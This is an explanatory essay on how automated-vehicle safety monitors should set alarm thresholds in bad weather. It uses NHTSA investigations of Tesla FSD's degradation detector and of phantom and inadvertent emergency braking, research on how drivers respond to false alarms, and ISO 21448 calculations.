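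Camera monitors that predict failures still lack such a comparison in bad weather. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulated day-night cycle, rain and snow, with thresholds set from nominal driving. Another team could use their published data on crashes and road departures to test a separate threshold for each kind of weather and count missed faults and false alarms at several values of λ.

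## Can a vehicle recognise the conditions that should change its threshold?

Becker and colleagues could take the weather from labels stored with each photograph, but a moving car has to estimate it from its own sensors or outside data. A threshold that depends on the weather can only be as good as that estimate. Taylor and colleagues tried to pick a threshold for each image, but every attempt failed. Road grip is hard to estimate before the car brakes, and the car may have to detect fog with the same camera whose view the fog obscures.

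### The cost of a wrong weather estimate

The invented monitor with bell-curve scores shows how accurate the estimate has to be. Its healthy and faulty scores are centred on 0 and 3 on a dry road and on 1 and 4 in rain, so the threshold should be 2 on a dry road and 3 in rain. Suppose a weather classifier is right 95% of the time in both conditions. In rain, the monitor raises false alarms on about 3% of fault-free frames, compared with 2.3% for a perfect classifier and 15.9% for a threshold that stays at 2. On a dry road, it misses 17.6% of faulty frames, compared with 15.9% for a perfect classifier. A fairly good classifier therefore keeps most of the benefit, as long as its errors are unrelated to the faults.

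If the classifier and the monitor use the same camera, their errors are likely to be related. A film of dirt on the lens blurs the image much as drizzle does. If the classifier mistakes four out of five dirty lenses for rain, the threshold rises to 3 in those cases. The monitor then misses 43% of the frames with a dirty lens on a dry road, nearly three times as many as with a fixed threshold. Test drives with a clean lens would not reveal this, because the classifier would still be right 95% of the time. Engineers therefore have to test the classifier with faulty sensors in good weather as well as with working sensors in bad weather.

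### Where a car can get its information

The table compares possible sources for a car whose monitor depends on a camera. The camera, lidar and radar rows draw on test-hall measurements by Sezgin and colleagues, and the other rows follow from how each source works.

| Source | What it can detect | How late | Does it fail together with the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Darkness, blur, changes in brightness | A few frames, or seconds with averaging | Yes |
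| Rain sensor on the windscreen | Drops on the glass | Seconds | Rarely, but it does not detect fog or glare |
| Road-wetness sensor | Water under the car or spray from its tyres | After the car reaches the wet road | Rarely |
| Lidar | Droplets in the air, missing ground points | A few frames, or seconds with averaging | In fog, but not in darkness |
| Radar | Raindrops within about 11 metres | A few frames, or seconds with averaging | Rarely, but fog looks much like dry air |
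| Map and clock | Night, low sun, tunnels, bridges that freeze early | In advance | No |
| Weather forecast | Rain, frost or fog across a district | Minutes to hours old | No |
| Other vehicles | Conditions on the road ahead | Minutes, if another car has passed | Yes, if they use similar cameras |

No single source is enough for a vehicle to recognise every relevant condition. A forecast can predict fog across a valley but cannot locate a fog bank just past the next bend. Another car can locate the bank, but only if its own sensors recognised the fog. Glare is easier to predict, because the date, time, position and heading determine where the sun is relative to the camera. The car can therefore anticipate turning into a low sun, although it may take unnecessary precautions if the sky is overcast.

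In the test hall, lidar gave the clearest signs of fog. In dry air, the nearest point it detected was usually the ground. In fog, it lost most of its ground points and detected droplets right in front of the sensor, and its average signal strength was higher than in any other condition. Fog disturbed radar much less, so radar still detected the test car, but its readings barely showed the fog. The group of detections nearest to the radar grew in light rain and further in heavy rain, but in fog it was about the same size as in dry air.

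Camera images were blurrier in fog than in any other daytime condition. But images taken in the dark were blurrier still, perhaps because the camera used longer exposures, so a rule based on sharpness would confuse night with fog unless it also used the time of day.

Reliable statistics also take time to collect. The lidar's ground counts are averages over 50 frames, which take 2.5 seconds to record at 20 frames a second. A car travelling at 25 metres a second covers more than 60 metres in that time. A shorter average would respond sooner but vary more from moment to moment.

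### Grading the sensor instead of the weather

A car doesn't have to identify the weather if it can tell how well its sensors are working. Sezgin and colleagues built a monitor that estimates this. To create training labels, they measured how well each sensor perceived the test car, using the spread of lidar points on the car, the number of radar detections, and, for the camera, an object detector's confidence and the accuracy of the box it drew around the car. They then used a genetic algorithm, which improves rules by repeated variation and selection, to tune if-then rules that predict these labels from general properties of the data. They preferred rules to a neural network because safety engineers need methods they can inspect.

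The paper shows sample frames from tests on new data but reports no error rates, so we don't know how often the grades are right. In one sample, the monitor rated a daytime camera image in fog as good and a night-time one as moderate, although visibility in the hall's fog was only about 8 metres. The object detector had found the test car in both images. The monitor grades the lidar and radar for each band of distance, but it apparently gives the camera one grade for the whole image, so "good" may mean only that the camera can see a nearby car. On a wet road with a grip of 0.4 and a one-second delay before braking, a car that can see 8 metres ahead can stop in time only at 18 km/h or less.

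### Tesla's degradation detector

A US defect investigation concerns such a monitor in cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, and relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

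NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects degraded vision and alerts the driver in time to respond. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it closed that evaluation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to the trade site Just Auto, NHTSA must complete the engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. The agency's opening document for EA26002, which has the same title, gives a count of 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage.

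NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes it has reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, and both count as misses. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

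The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned that both the original and the updated detector fail to recognise degraded vision or to warn properly.

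The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a miss rate without knowing how often FSD drove into glare, fog or dust, and how often the detector warned in time. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them concern the detector's thresholds and timing:

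- the time from when fog, glare or dust first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until it alerts the driver;
- the confidence value at which each alert goes off;
- the cutoffs of two versions of the detector, with counts of their correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences;
- any changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including changes to thresholds, and their effect on misses;
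- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The question about false braking could matter most for the choice of threshold. If Tesla made the system less sensitive so that cars would not brake for nothing in fog or glare, it may have reduced false alarms but increased misses. NHTSA's documents do not show how Tesla set the detector's threshold, or whether that threshold changes with the conditions. The case is evidence that a car can fail to recognise poor visibility, but not evidence for or against adaptive thresholds.

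NHTSA also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. In *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Electrek infers that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but acknowledges that the document's contents are not public.

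Tesla holds that cameras alone are safer than cameras combined with ordinary radar. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in messages that Electrek published that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" now that camera vision has improved so much. He accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar has now been widely available for years. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of reading the camera sensors, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim, and whether public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" are accurate.

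Musk's argument has some force, because ghost targets will make a car brake unnecessarily more often if it brakes whenever either the radar or the camera reports an obstacle. But radar can help a degradation detector without controlling the brakes. If the radar repeatedly detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing, one of them is wrong, and the car can warn the driver or slow down gently without knowing whether the cause is fog, glare or dirt. Radar readings alone barely revealed the fog in the test hall, but comparing them with the camera's output could have revealed it.

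Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on alert thresholds, false braking and "Radar Saves Us". Neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, still described the investigation as under way on 5 December 2026, though the site labels the article as AI-generated.

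### Mapping the limits in advance

Carmakers can measure beforehand which conditions a car's perception can handle, so that the car has less to work out for itself. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, from November 2026, tests how many measurements this takes. Its method simulates fog, low light, rain and snow in labelled road photographs, at nine strengths each. A detector passes a given combination if its F1 score is at least 0.65. For each new test, the method chooses the combination whose result should settle the most doubtful cases.

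With three factors, testing stopped after an average of about 69 of the 729 possible tests. In 188 of 190 runs, the procedure had by then wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing combinations and wrongly failed at most 5% of the acceptable ones. Using another detector's limits gave the wrong answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 0.95% for the detector's own limits. Good performance in clear weather does not guarantee wide limits. The detector with the highest F1 score on clear images was the only one of three to fail with fog at half strength and the lowest light level.

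Predicting the limits at a new spot on a familiar drive was much harder, even with a clear image of that spot.

| Error | No tests at the new spot | Four tests there |
|---|---|---|
| False passes (share of failing conditions) | 22.2% | 16.1% |
| False alarms (share of acceptable conditions) | 31.3% | 27.0% |

With four tests, a car that relied on these predictions would still keep driving in about one in six of the conditions where its detector falls short. The tests also need images in which people have labelled the vehicles, so a robotaxi operator could run them before opening a route, but a car that has just entered a fog bank could not.

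The car would also have to estimate how strong the fog is. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the weather themselves. In one example, fog, low light and rain were each at a third of full strength, and the detector passed. The nearest failing condition was 0.16 away, on a scale where each factor runs from 0 to 1. A combined error of that size in the car's weather estimate, in the worst direction, would change the result from pass to fail.

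### Recognising an object before it is too late to stop

Recognition must also come early enough to be useful, which an F1 score doesn't measure. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses stopping distance to judge this. In its simulations, a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h, and five object detectors each give a confidence that the sign is there. The average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, and stay at or above that level afterwards.

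With a one-second reaction time, the calculated stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt with a grip of 0.25. But the simulations used the dry-road distance in all weather. Some rainy simulations that passed might therefore have failed with the wet-road distance, which requires recognition from about twice as far away.

The first set had 972 simulations, and a second, harsher set had 1,056. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun or darkness affected recognition most. The table gives four cases from the first set, in which a parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

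| Conditions | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 13.6 m |
| Rainy night | 12.6 m |
| Rainy day | 11–12 m |
| Cloudy night with rain and fog | 11–12 m |

In all four cases, the car recognised the ambulance at about half the dry-road stopping distance or less. Recognition was almost as late on the clear day as in the other conditions, so the ambulance caused most of the delay, and the weather shortened the recognition distance by only another one to three metres. Even a perfect estimate of the weather would therefore not have warned the car of the main problem.

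In these simulations, a monitor that treated disagreement between detectors as evidence that conditions were too difficult would have found nothing wrong when a warning was most useful. On the clear day, the average confidence was almost zero when the car reached its stopping distance, so all five detectors agreed that there was no sign. They began to disagree widely only after that. In another simulation, with an altered stop sign in clear weather, the average dropped to about 0.15 at 32 metres and the detectors' values moved closer together. All five had learned from the same collection of photographs, which may be one reason they failed together.

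### Slowing down instead of changing the threshold

Some of these problems become smaller if the car responds to uncertainty by changing its speed and not its threshold. If it can perceive a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, its highest safe speed follows from the stopping-distance formula:

speed = μ*g* × (√(*t*² + 2*d*/(μ*g*)) − *t*)

The symbols μ, *g* and *t* stand for grip, gravity and braking delay, as before, and the table assumes a delay of one second.

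| Distance at which the car can perceive an obstacle | Highest speed, grip 0.8 | Highest speed, grip 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 117 km/h | 88 km/h |
| 50 m | 76 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 20 m | 42 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 8 m | 21 km/h | 18 km/h |

The delay is longer if a supervising driver has to notice an alert and take over. With a delay of three seconds instead of one, a car that can see 100 metres on the slippery road has to stay below 67 km/h instead of 88.

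Slowing down works regardless of what has reduced how far the car's sensors can detect things. It also makes a miss less harmful, since an impact at half the speed has a quarter of the energy. The threshold stays fixed, so engineers can test it in the usual way. Slowing down unnecessarily makes the trip a little longer, whereas raising the threshold by mistake can hide a fault.

The car still has to estimate how far its sensors can detect objects. In fog, a camera may detect nothing because the road is empty or because the fog hides what is on it. Lidar can partly resolve this, because the most distant ground points it detects roughly indicate its range. Lane markings can provide a similar estimate for a camera. Slowing down also does little to reduce false alarms from a monitor like SelfOracle, because a wet street looks just as unfamiliar at 30 km/h as at 60. However, an alarm at the lower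 speed needs a less drastic response.

A second option is to restrict the operational design domain, so that the automated system does not start, or hands over control, in conditions it cannot handle. A forecast may be good enough for deciding not to start, because it comes early and does not depend on the car's cameras. Sudden fog is harder to deal with, because the driver may have to take over just when the road is most difficult to see. A driverless car has to find somewhere to stop, and stopping in a motorway lane in fog endangers the traffic behind it.

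The third option is to add another sensor, whose value depends on how often it fails at the same time as the camera. Suppose the camera fails to recognise fog in 20% of cases and the second sensor fails in 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail in only 2% of cases, so the second sensor cuts missed fog by nine-tenths. If the second sensor fails only when the camera does, both fail in 10% of cases, and missed fog falls by half. A carmaker has to record both sensors in the same fog to find out which case is closer to the truth, because separate accuracy figures don't show how often the sensors fail together.

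A carmaker can combine all of these. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla changed how FSD controls its speed in bad weather with version 15, released in November 2026. That could help once the car has detected poor visibility. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector either missed the poor visibility or warned too late, so a rule for slowing down that relied on the same detector would have started just as late.

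## How many false alarms one avoided miss is worth

An engineer who picks a threshold also implicitly picks a cost ratio λ, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. For the invented monitor on a dry road, with faults in 0.1% of moments, the lowest-cost formula implies that a threshold of 2 is best only if λ is about 220, and a threshold of 3 only if λ is about 11. A carmaker that moves from 2 to 3 because customers complain about false alarms has therefore reduced the weight of a miss by a factor of about 20. The implied ratio also depends on how rare faults are. If they are ten times rarer, a threshold of 2 implies a λ of about 2,200.

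### What the car does after an alarm

A false alarm that lights a dashboard lamp only makes the driver glance at the dashboard. A needless request to take over may hand the car to someone who isn't ready, and needless hard braking can injure people in two cars. The benefit of a correct alarm varies too, because a lamp prevents a crash only if the driver notices it and acts. A car with staged responses, like DeepGuard's, therefore needs a separate ratio for each stage.

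Much of the physical danger of needless braking comes from the traffic behind. If the following driver copies the braking exactly, but after a delay, then

gap used up = speed lost × delay

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a slowdown of 6.7 metres a second (24 km/h) uses up 10 metres of the gap between two cars. At 90 km/h, a car one second behind has a gap of 25 metres, so it doesn't hit the car in front. If the car in front brakes to a standstill, that would use up 37.5 metres, and the car behind hits it.

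The table compares that collision with the one a correct alarm would have prevented, in which the car hits a stationary obstacle at full speed. It assumes that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that harm grows with the square of the closing speed. The last two columns give the resulting λ.

| Speed | Impact after a miss | Impact from behind after a false alarm | λ, car always one second behind | λ, car there one time in 50 |
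|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 12.5 m/s | 10 m/s | 1.6 | 80 |
| 90 km/h | 25 m/s | 12 m/s | 4.3 | 220 |
| 130 km/h | 36 m/s | 12 m/s | 9 | 450 |

The acceptable number of false alarms rises with speed, because hitting the obstacle does more damage while the damage from being hit from behind levels off. How closely other vehicles follow matters more than speed. If everyone left a two-second gap, these false alarms would cause only fright and discomfort, not collisions.

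The ratio is lower if drivers would usually notice the obstacle without an alarm. If they brake in time in nine out of ten cases that the monitor misses, every λ in the table is a tenth as large. At 90 km/h with a car always close behind, one false alarm is then worse than two misses.

The example also leaves out what happens after the car stops. If it stays in a motorway lane, the next vehicle may arrive at full speed, and the false alarm can do as much harm as a miss.

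### Slowdowns in 695,000 Teslas

The strongest evidence that false alarms can do little harm comes from a US investigation, PE22002, into what drivers call *phantom braking*. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after owners of Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 complained that their cars slowed down for no reason. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla when it closed the case on 29 June 2026. Removing duplicates left about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 cars, and none recorded a crash or an injury.

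Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the case because the cars stayed in their lanes, the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision, and there was little evidence of danger to drivers. The gap formula supports this reasoning, since losing 20 mph uses up 13 metres, about half the gap for a driver following one second behind at 90 km/h.

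None of the 25,900 reports involved a crash. By the same statistical rule that gave 3,000 hours of testing for a rate of one in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 8,600 per slowdown. Thousands of such slowdowns could be acceptable to prevent one crash if the reports are a fair sample, but they probably aren't. Drivers are more likely to report a frightening slowdown than a mild one, which would make the true risk lower. However, a driver who crashed might not have realised that the car had braked on its own, which would make the true risk higher.

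Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the slowdowns. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but it is unclear from the counts by how much. Complaints to NHTSA also rose after publicity, including a recall and the opening of the investigation, so part of the fall may reflect fading attention. The agency gives no count of real obstacles that the cars failed to brake for, before or after the updates, so it is unclear whether the updates also caused more misses.

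The investigation concerned slowdowns involving cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance functions. NHTSA treats these as separate from automatic emergency braking, which also sounds a collision warning. In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak deceleration, duration and speeds of 148 recorded slowdowns already classed as false positives (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024). These figures would help to estimate the danger to following traffic, but the closing summary doesn't include them. NHTSA adds that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

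### Emergency braking with nothing ahead

NHTSA took another investigation, PE23017, further with far fewer reports. It concerned 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas vehicles whose emergency braking allegedly came on with no obstacle ahead. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 264 separate reports, with two crashes and eight incidents in which 12 people were allegedly hurt. At least six of those eight incidents involved no reported crash, so the braking itself may have caused the injuries.

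Volkswagen replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. In December 2024, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA24004, of the 101,066 vehicles from 2019. Those vehicles had the highest rate of inadvertent braking reports among comparable Volkswagens. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a copy of the case file on CarComplaints, lists the analysis as pending, with no recall.

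A month later, the agency began a similar analysis of Honda Insights and Passports, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). The agency had received 106 complaints, including reports of three crashes, according to Fox 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking* (2025).

| Vehicles | What the car did | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reported crashes |
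|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Slowed down under cruise control or driver assistance | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | Emergency braking | 156,376 | 264 | 2 (1 in 132 reports) |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 295,125 | 106 | 3 (1 in 35 reports) |

A report of needless emergency braking was therefore at least 65 times as likely to involve a crash as a report of a Tesla slowdown. The real difference in danger may be much smaller, because only one Atlas in about 590 has a report and owners may have reported only the worst events. Still, NHTSA closed the Tesla case, which had 25,900 reports, and continued the Atlas case, which had 264. This suggests that it gives much more weight to the severity of false alarms than to their number.

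### The French complaints

On 30 June 2026, Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* reported that several drivers had started a group action in the Aix-en-Provence court over phantom braking. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* says there are eleven. One says her Ford Focus suddenly stopped at about 100 km/h on a motorway, with her children in the car, and veered towards the barrier. Her insurer held her responsible for the crash. Another says her Dacia braked to a stop as she left a roundabout, and that she now switches off emergency braking before every drive.

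Switching the system off has the same effect as setting an infinite alarm threshold, since it stops all false alarms but also misses every real emergency. The harm of a false alarm should therefore include the protection drivers lose if it leads them to switch the system off.

Manufacturers dispute that there is a problem, and drivers can do little to prove one. *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, a written question to the government from the French member of parliament Daubié in July 2025, describes a car that went from 130 km/h to a standstill on the A40 motorway and was then struck from behind. It notes that owners can obtain the technical data only through a court-ordered examination or with the manufacturer's agreement. In what appears to be the same crash, The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’* reports that the police asked for a technical examination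 but the prosecutor's office declined. The driver has since gathered more than 600 responses from other motorists.

The transport ministry's market-surveillance service is investigating unexpected braking, and the Connexion reports that it is looking at software defects, badly calibrated sensors and faulty integration as possible causes. The ministry's online form, Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, collects reports by make and model. These reports can show which models to examine but, like other complaint counts, can't give a false-alarm rate. A driver who overlooked a real obstacle would make the same complaint as one whose car braked for no reason, so the car's own recordings are needed to tell the two apart.

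### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two fatal crashes in the United States show how dangerous a stationary car on a motorway can be, though nobody has established that a false alarm caused either one. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was unclear why the car had stopped, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025), which relied on the Florida Highway Patrol's account. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit another Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Arizona, and the Model 3's driver died.

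Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* used the city, model, month and time to match the Florida crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. The report lists the car's speed as zero and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes the same entries for the Arizona crash. Tesla withheld the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information, so the public filings don't show whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

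Carmakers have to file such reports when driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The entries therefore don't show why the car stopped, especially if it had been stationary for more than 30 seconds. Phantom braking is one possible cause, and Electrek also mentions a medical emergency. The Next Web points out that Full Self-Driving makes a controlled stop if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. In that case the monitor could have been right about the driver, and the danger would have come from the stop itself. Tesla did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment for *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

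Both cars were from 2020, so neither was in the group NHTSA examined in PE22002, and both had come to a full stop, unlike the cars in those complaints. The crashes are therefore consistent with the agency's finding about brief slowdowns, but they are a reason to use a much lower cost ratio for any alarm that can leave a car stopped in fast traffic.

NHTSA found that the risk from a stopped robotaxi depended heavily on where it had stopped and how easily others could see it, according to GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024). The investigation covered hard braking and stranded vehicles at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A robotaxi with its hazard lights on in a slow city street is in much less danger than an unlit car on a freeway at night.

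### How drivers respond to false alarms

False alarms do further harm when a warning system leaves the braking to the driver, because drivers learn from them to ignore true alarms. In 1997, Parasuraman and colleagues argued that most collision warnings will be false, so drivers will stop believing them if designers set the threshold by the miss rate alone. They therefore want designers to consider how likely a warning is to be true as well.

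In laboratory experiments, people responded to fewer alarms when more of them were false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about nine in ten students, the percentage of alarms they responded to roughly matched the percentage that were true. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people also responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true.

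If drivers behaved like those students, a more sensitive monitor could protect them less. Suppose one threshold catches 80 of 100 hazards and half of its alarms are true, while a lower threshold catches 95 but only a quarter of its alarms are true. Drivers would respond to 40 hazards with the first threshold and about 24 with the second. Real drivers can check a warning by looking at the road, so the loss is probably smaller.

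In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003), 70 people used a driving simulator with collision alarms that were true 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Drivers swerved out of danger more successfully when the alarms were more reliable, but some still crashed even when every alarm was true. All three rates are far higher than a warning for rare hazards is likely to achieve on the road, so the experiment can't show how drivers react when only one alarm in hundreds is true.

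False alarms mainly make people slower to act when a monitor sounds, whereas repeated misses make them watch more closely when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the two in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, an experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task and watched for system failures with the help of an automatic aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less willing both to act on the aid's alarms and to trust its silence, while misses seemed to affect only their trust in its silence. The task was not driving, and nobody was in danger, so the result is weak evidence about the harm of a missed pedestrian.

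Some false alarms damage drivers' trust more than others. In a simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) separated alarms with no visible cause from unnecessary alarms that drivers could understand because something in the scene had looked like a threat. Alarms with no visible cause reduced trust and made drivers less likely to respond to later warnings. The understandable ones didn't, and even seemed to help. A warning about a car that turns off at the last moment may therefore do less harm than one set off by a shadow, although each counts as one false alarm. In bad weather, alarms caused by droplets or reflections that the driver can't see are probably the more damaging kind.

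Many drivers switch off a system that annoys them. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports the settings of 983 vehicles checked at dealers' service centres. Systems that warn of or brake for a frontal collision were on in 93% of the vehicles that had them, but systems that warn of or correct lane drift were on in 51%. The study did not vary the false-alarm rate, and drivers may dislike lane systems for other reasons, such as warnings when they cross a line on purpose.

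A small rise in the number of drivers who switch a system off can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. If a sensitive version would prevent 90% of certain crashes with every driver using it, it prevents 63% when 30% of drivers turn it off. A less sensitive version that would prevent 75% prevents 71% when only 5% turn it off. The harm of one more false alarm therefore depends on how many the driver has already had, so a single fixed λ is only an approximation.

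### Who could set the ratio

Manufacturers now decide how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth, usually without publishing the figure. They have the recorded drives and know how hard each version of the car brakes. But customers notice false alarms and complain about them, whereas they may blame a miss on themselves or another driver. A manufacturer that listens mainly to complaints would tend to set its thresholds too high. Fear of lawsuits over crashes could push it toward lower thresholds.

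Drivers could choose this trade-off themselves, and many cars already let them pick an early or late collision warning. This is reasonable for a sound that only the driver hears. But hard braking also affects the people in the car behind, and a miss can kill a pedestrian. These people have no say in the setting. A driver who usually travels on empty roads may also forget to change the setting before joining dense traffic.

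Regulators can take all these people into account, but so far they have set the ratio only indirectly. The US braking standard mostly pushes manufacturers towards lower thresholds, because its tests focus on detection. Defect investigations push thresholds back up, but only after owners have complained. A regulator could publish a maximum rate of needless hard braking per million kilometres, along with the detection tests. Manufacturers that couldn't meet both would have to improve their sensors or software. To check compliance, the regulator would need recordings from cars in use, which Daubié says French owners can't easily obtain and which Tesla partly withheld from the public in the two freeway crashes.

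ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, offers a way to calculate a limit. It treats unintended braking as a hazard if it results from the limits of the sensors or software. Developers have to judge how severe the harm could be and whether the people involved can control the situation. They then set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and derive a target for testing from it. For needless braking, the calculation can take this form:

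tolerable rate of needless braking = tolerable rate of harm / (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃)

Here *P*₁ is the chance that a vehicle is close behind, *P*₂ the chance that its driver then can't avoid a collision, and *P*₃ the chance that the collision injures someone. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one injury in 10 million hours of driving and estimates the three chances at 1 in 50, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. Their product is 1 in 2,500, so the car may brake hard needlessly once every 4,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit takes about 12,000 hours of driving without any needless hard braking. If the car only slows gently, and *P*₂ falls to 1 in 1,000, the limit becomes one needless slowdown every 40 hours.

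Someone still has to choose the tolerable rate of harm, because the standard supplies only the method. The calculation also limits false alarms without weighing them against misses. With driver assistance, manufacturers can argue that the driver is still responsible for braking, so a miss leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the system, while needless braking creates a new danger. This reasoning favors a high threshold. In a driverless car, nobody else can brake, so the same threshold would give far too little weight to a miss.
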